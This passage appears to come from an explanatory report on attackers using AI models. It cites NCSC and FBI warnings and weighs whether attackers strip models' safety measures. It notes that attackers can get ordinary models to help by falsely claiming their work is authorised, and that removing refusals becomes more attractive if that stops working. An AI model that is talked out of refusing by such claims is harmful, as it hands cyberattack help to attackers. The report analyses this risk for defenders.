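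Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals can use the same models for defence. However, the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, according to Martin.

None of these accounts shows that attackers used models stripped of their safety measures. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a broader warning from 5 December, describes how to recognise automated attacks but doesn't link them to stripped models. The earlier FBI alert names model families, so a stripped copy of DeepSeek or GLM could be among those it describes. But attackers have little reason to look for a stripped copy while they can get the ordinary version to help by claiming that their work is authorised. If developers made it harder to talk their models out of refusing, more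 attackers would have a reason to remove the refusals.
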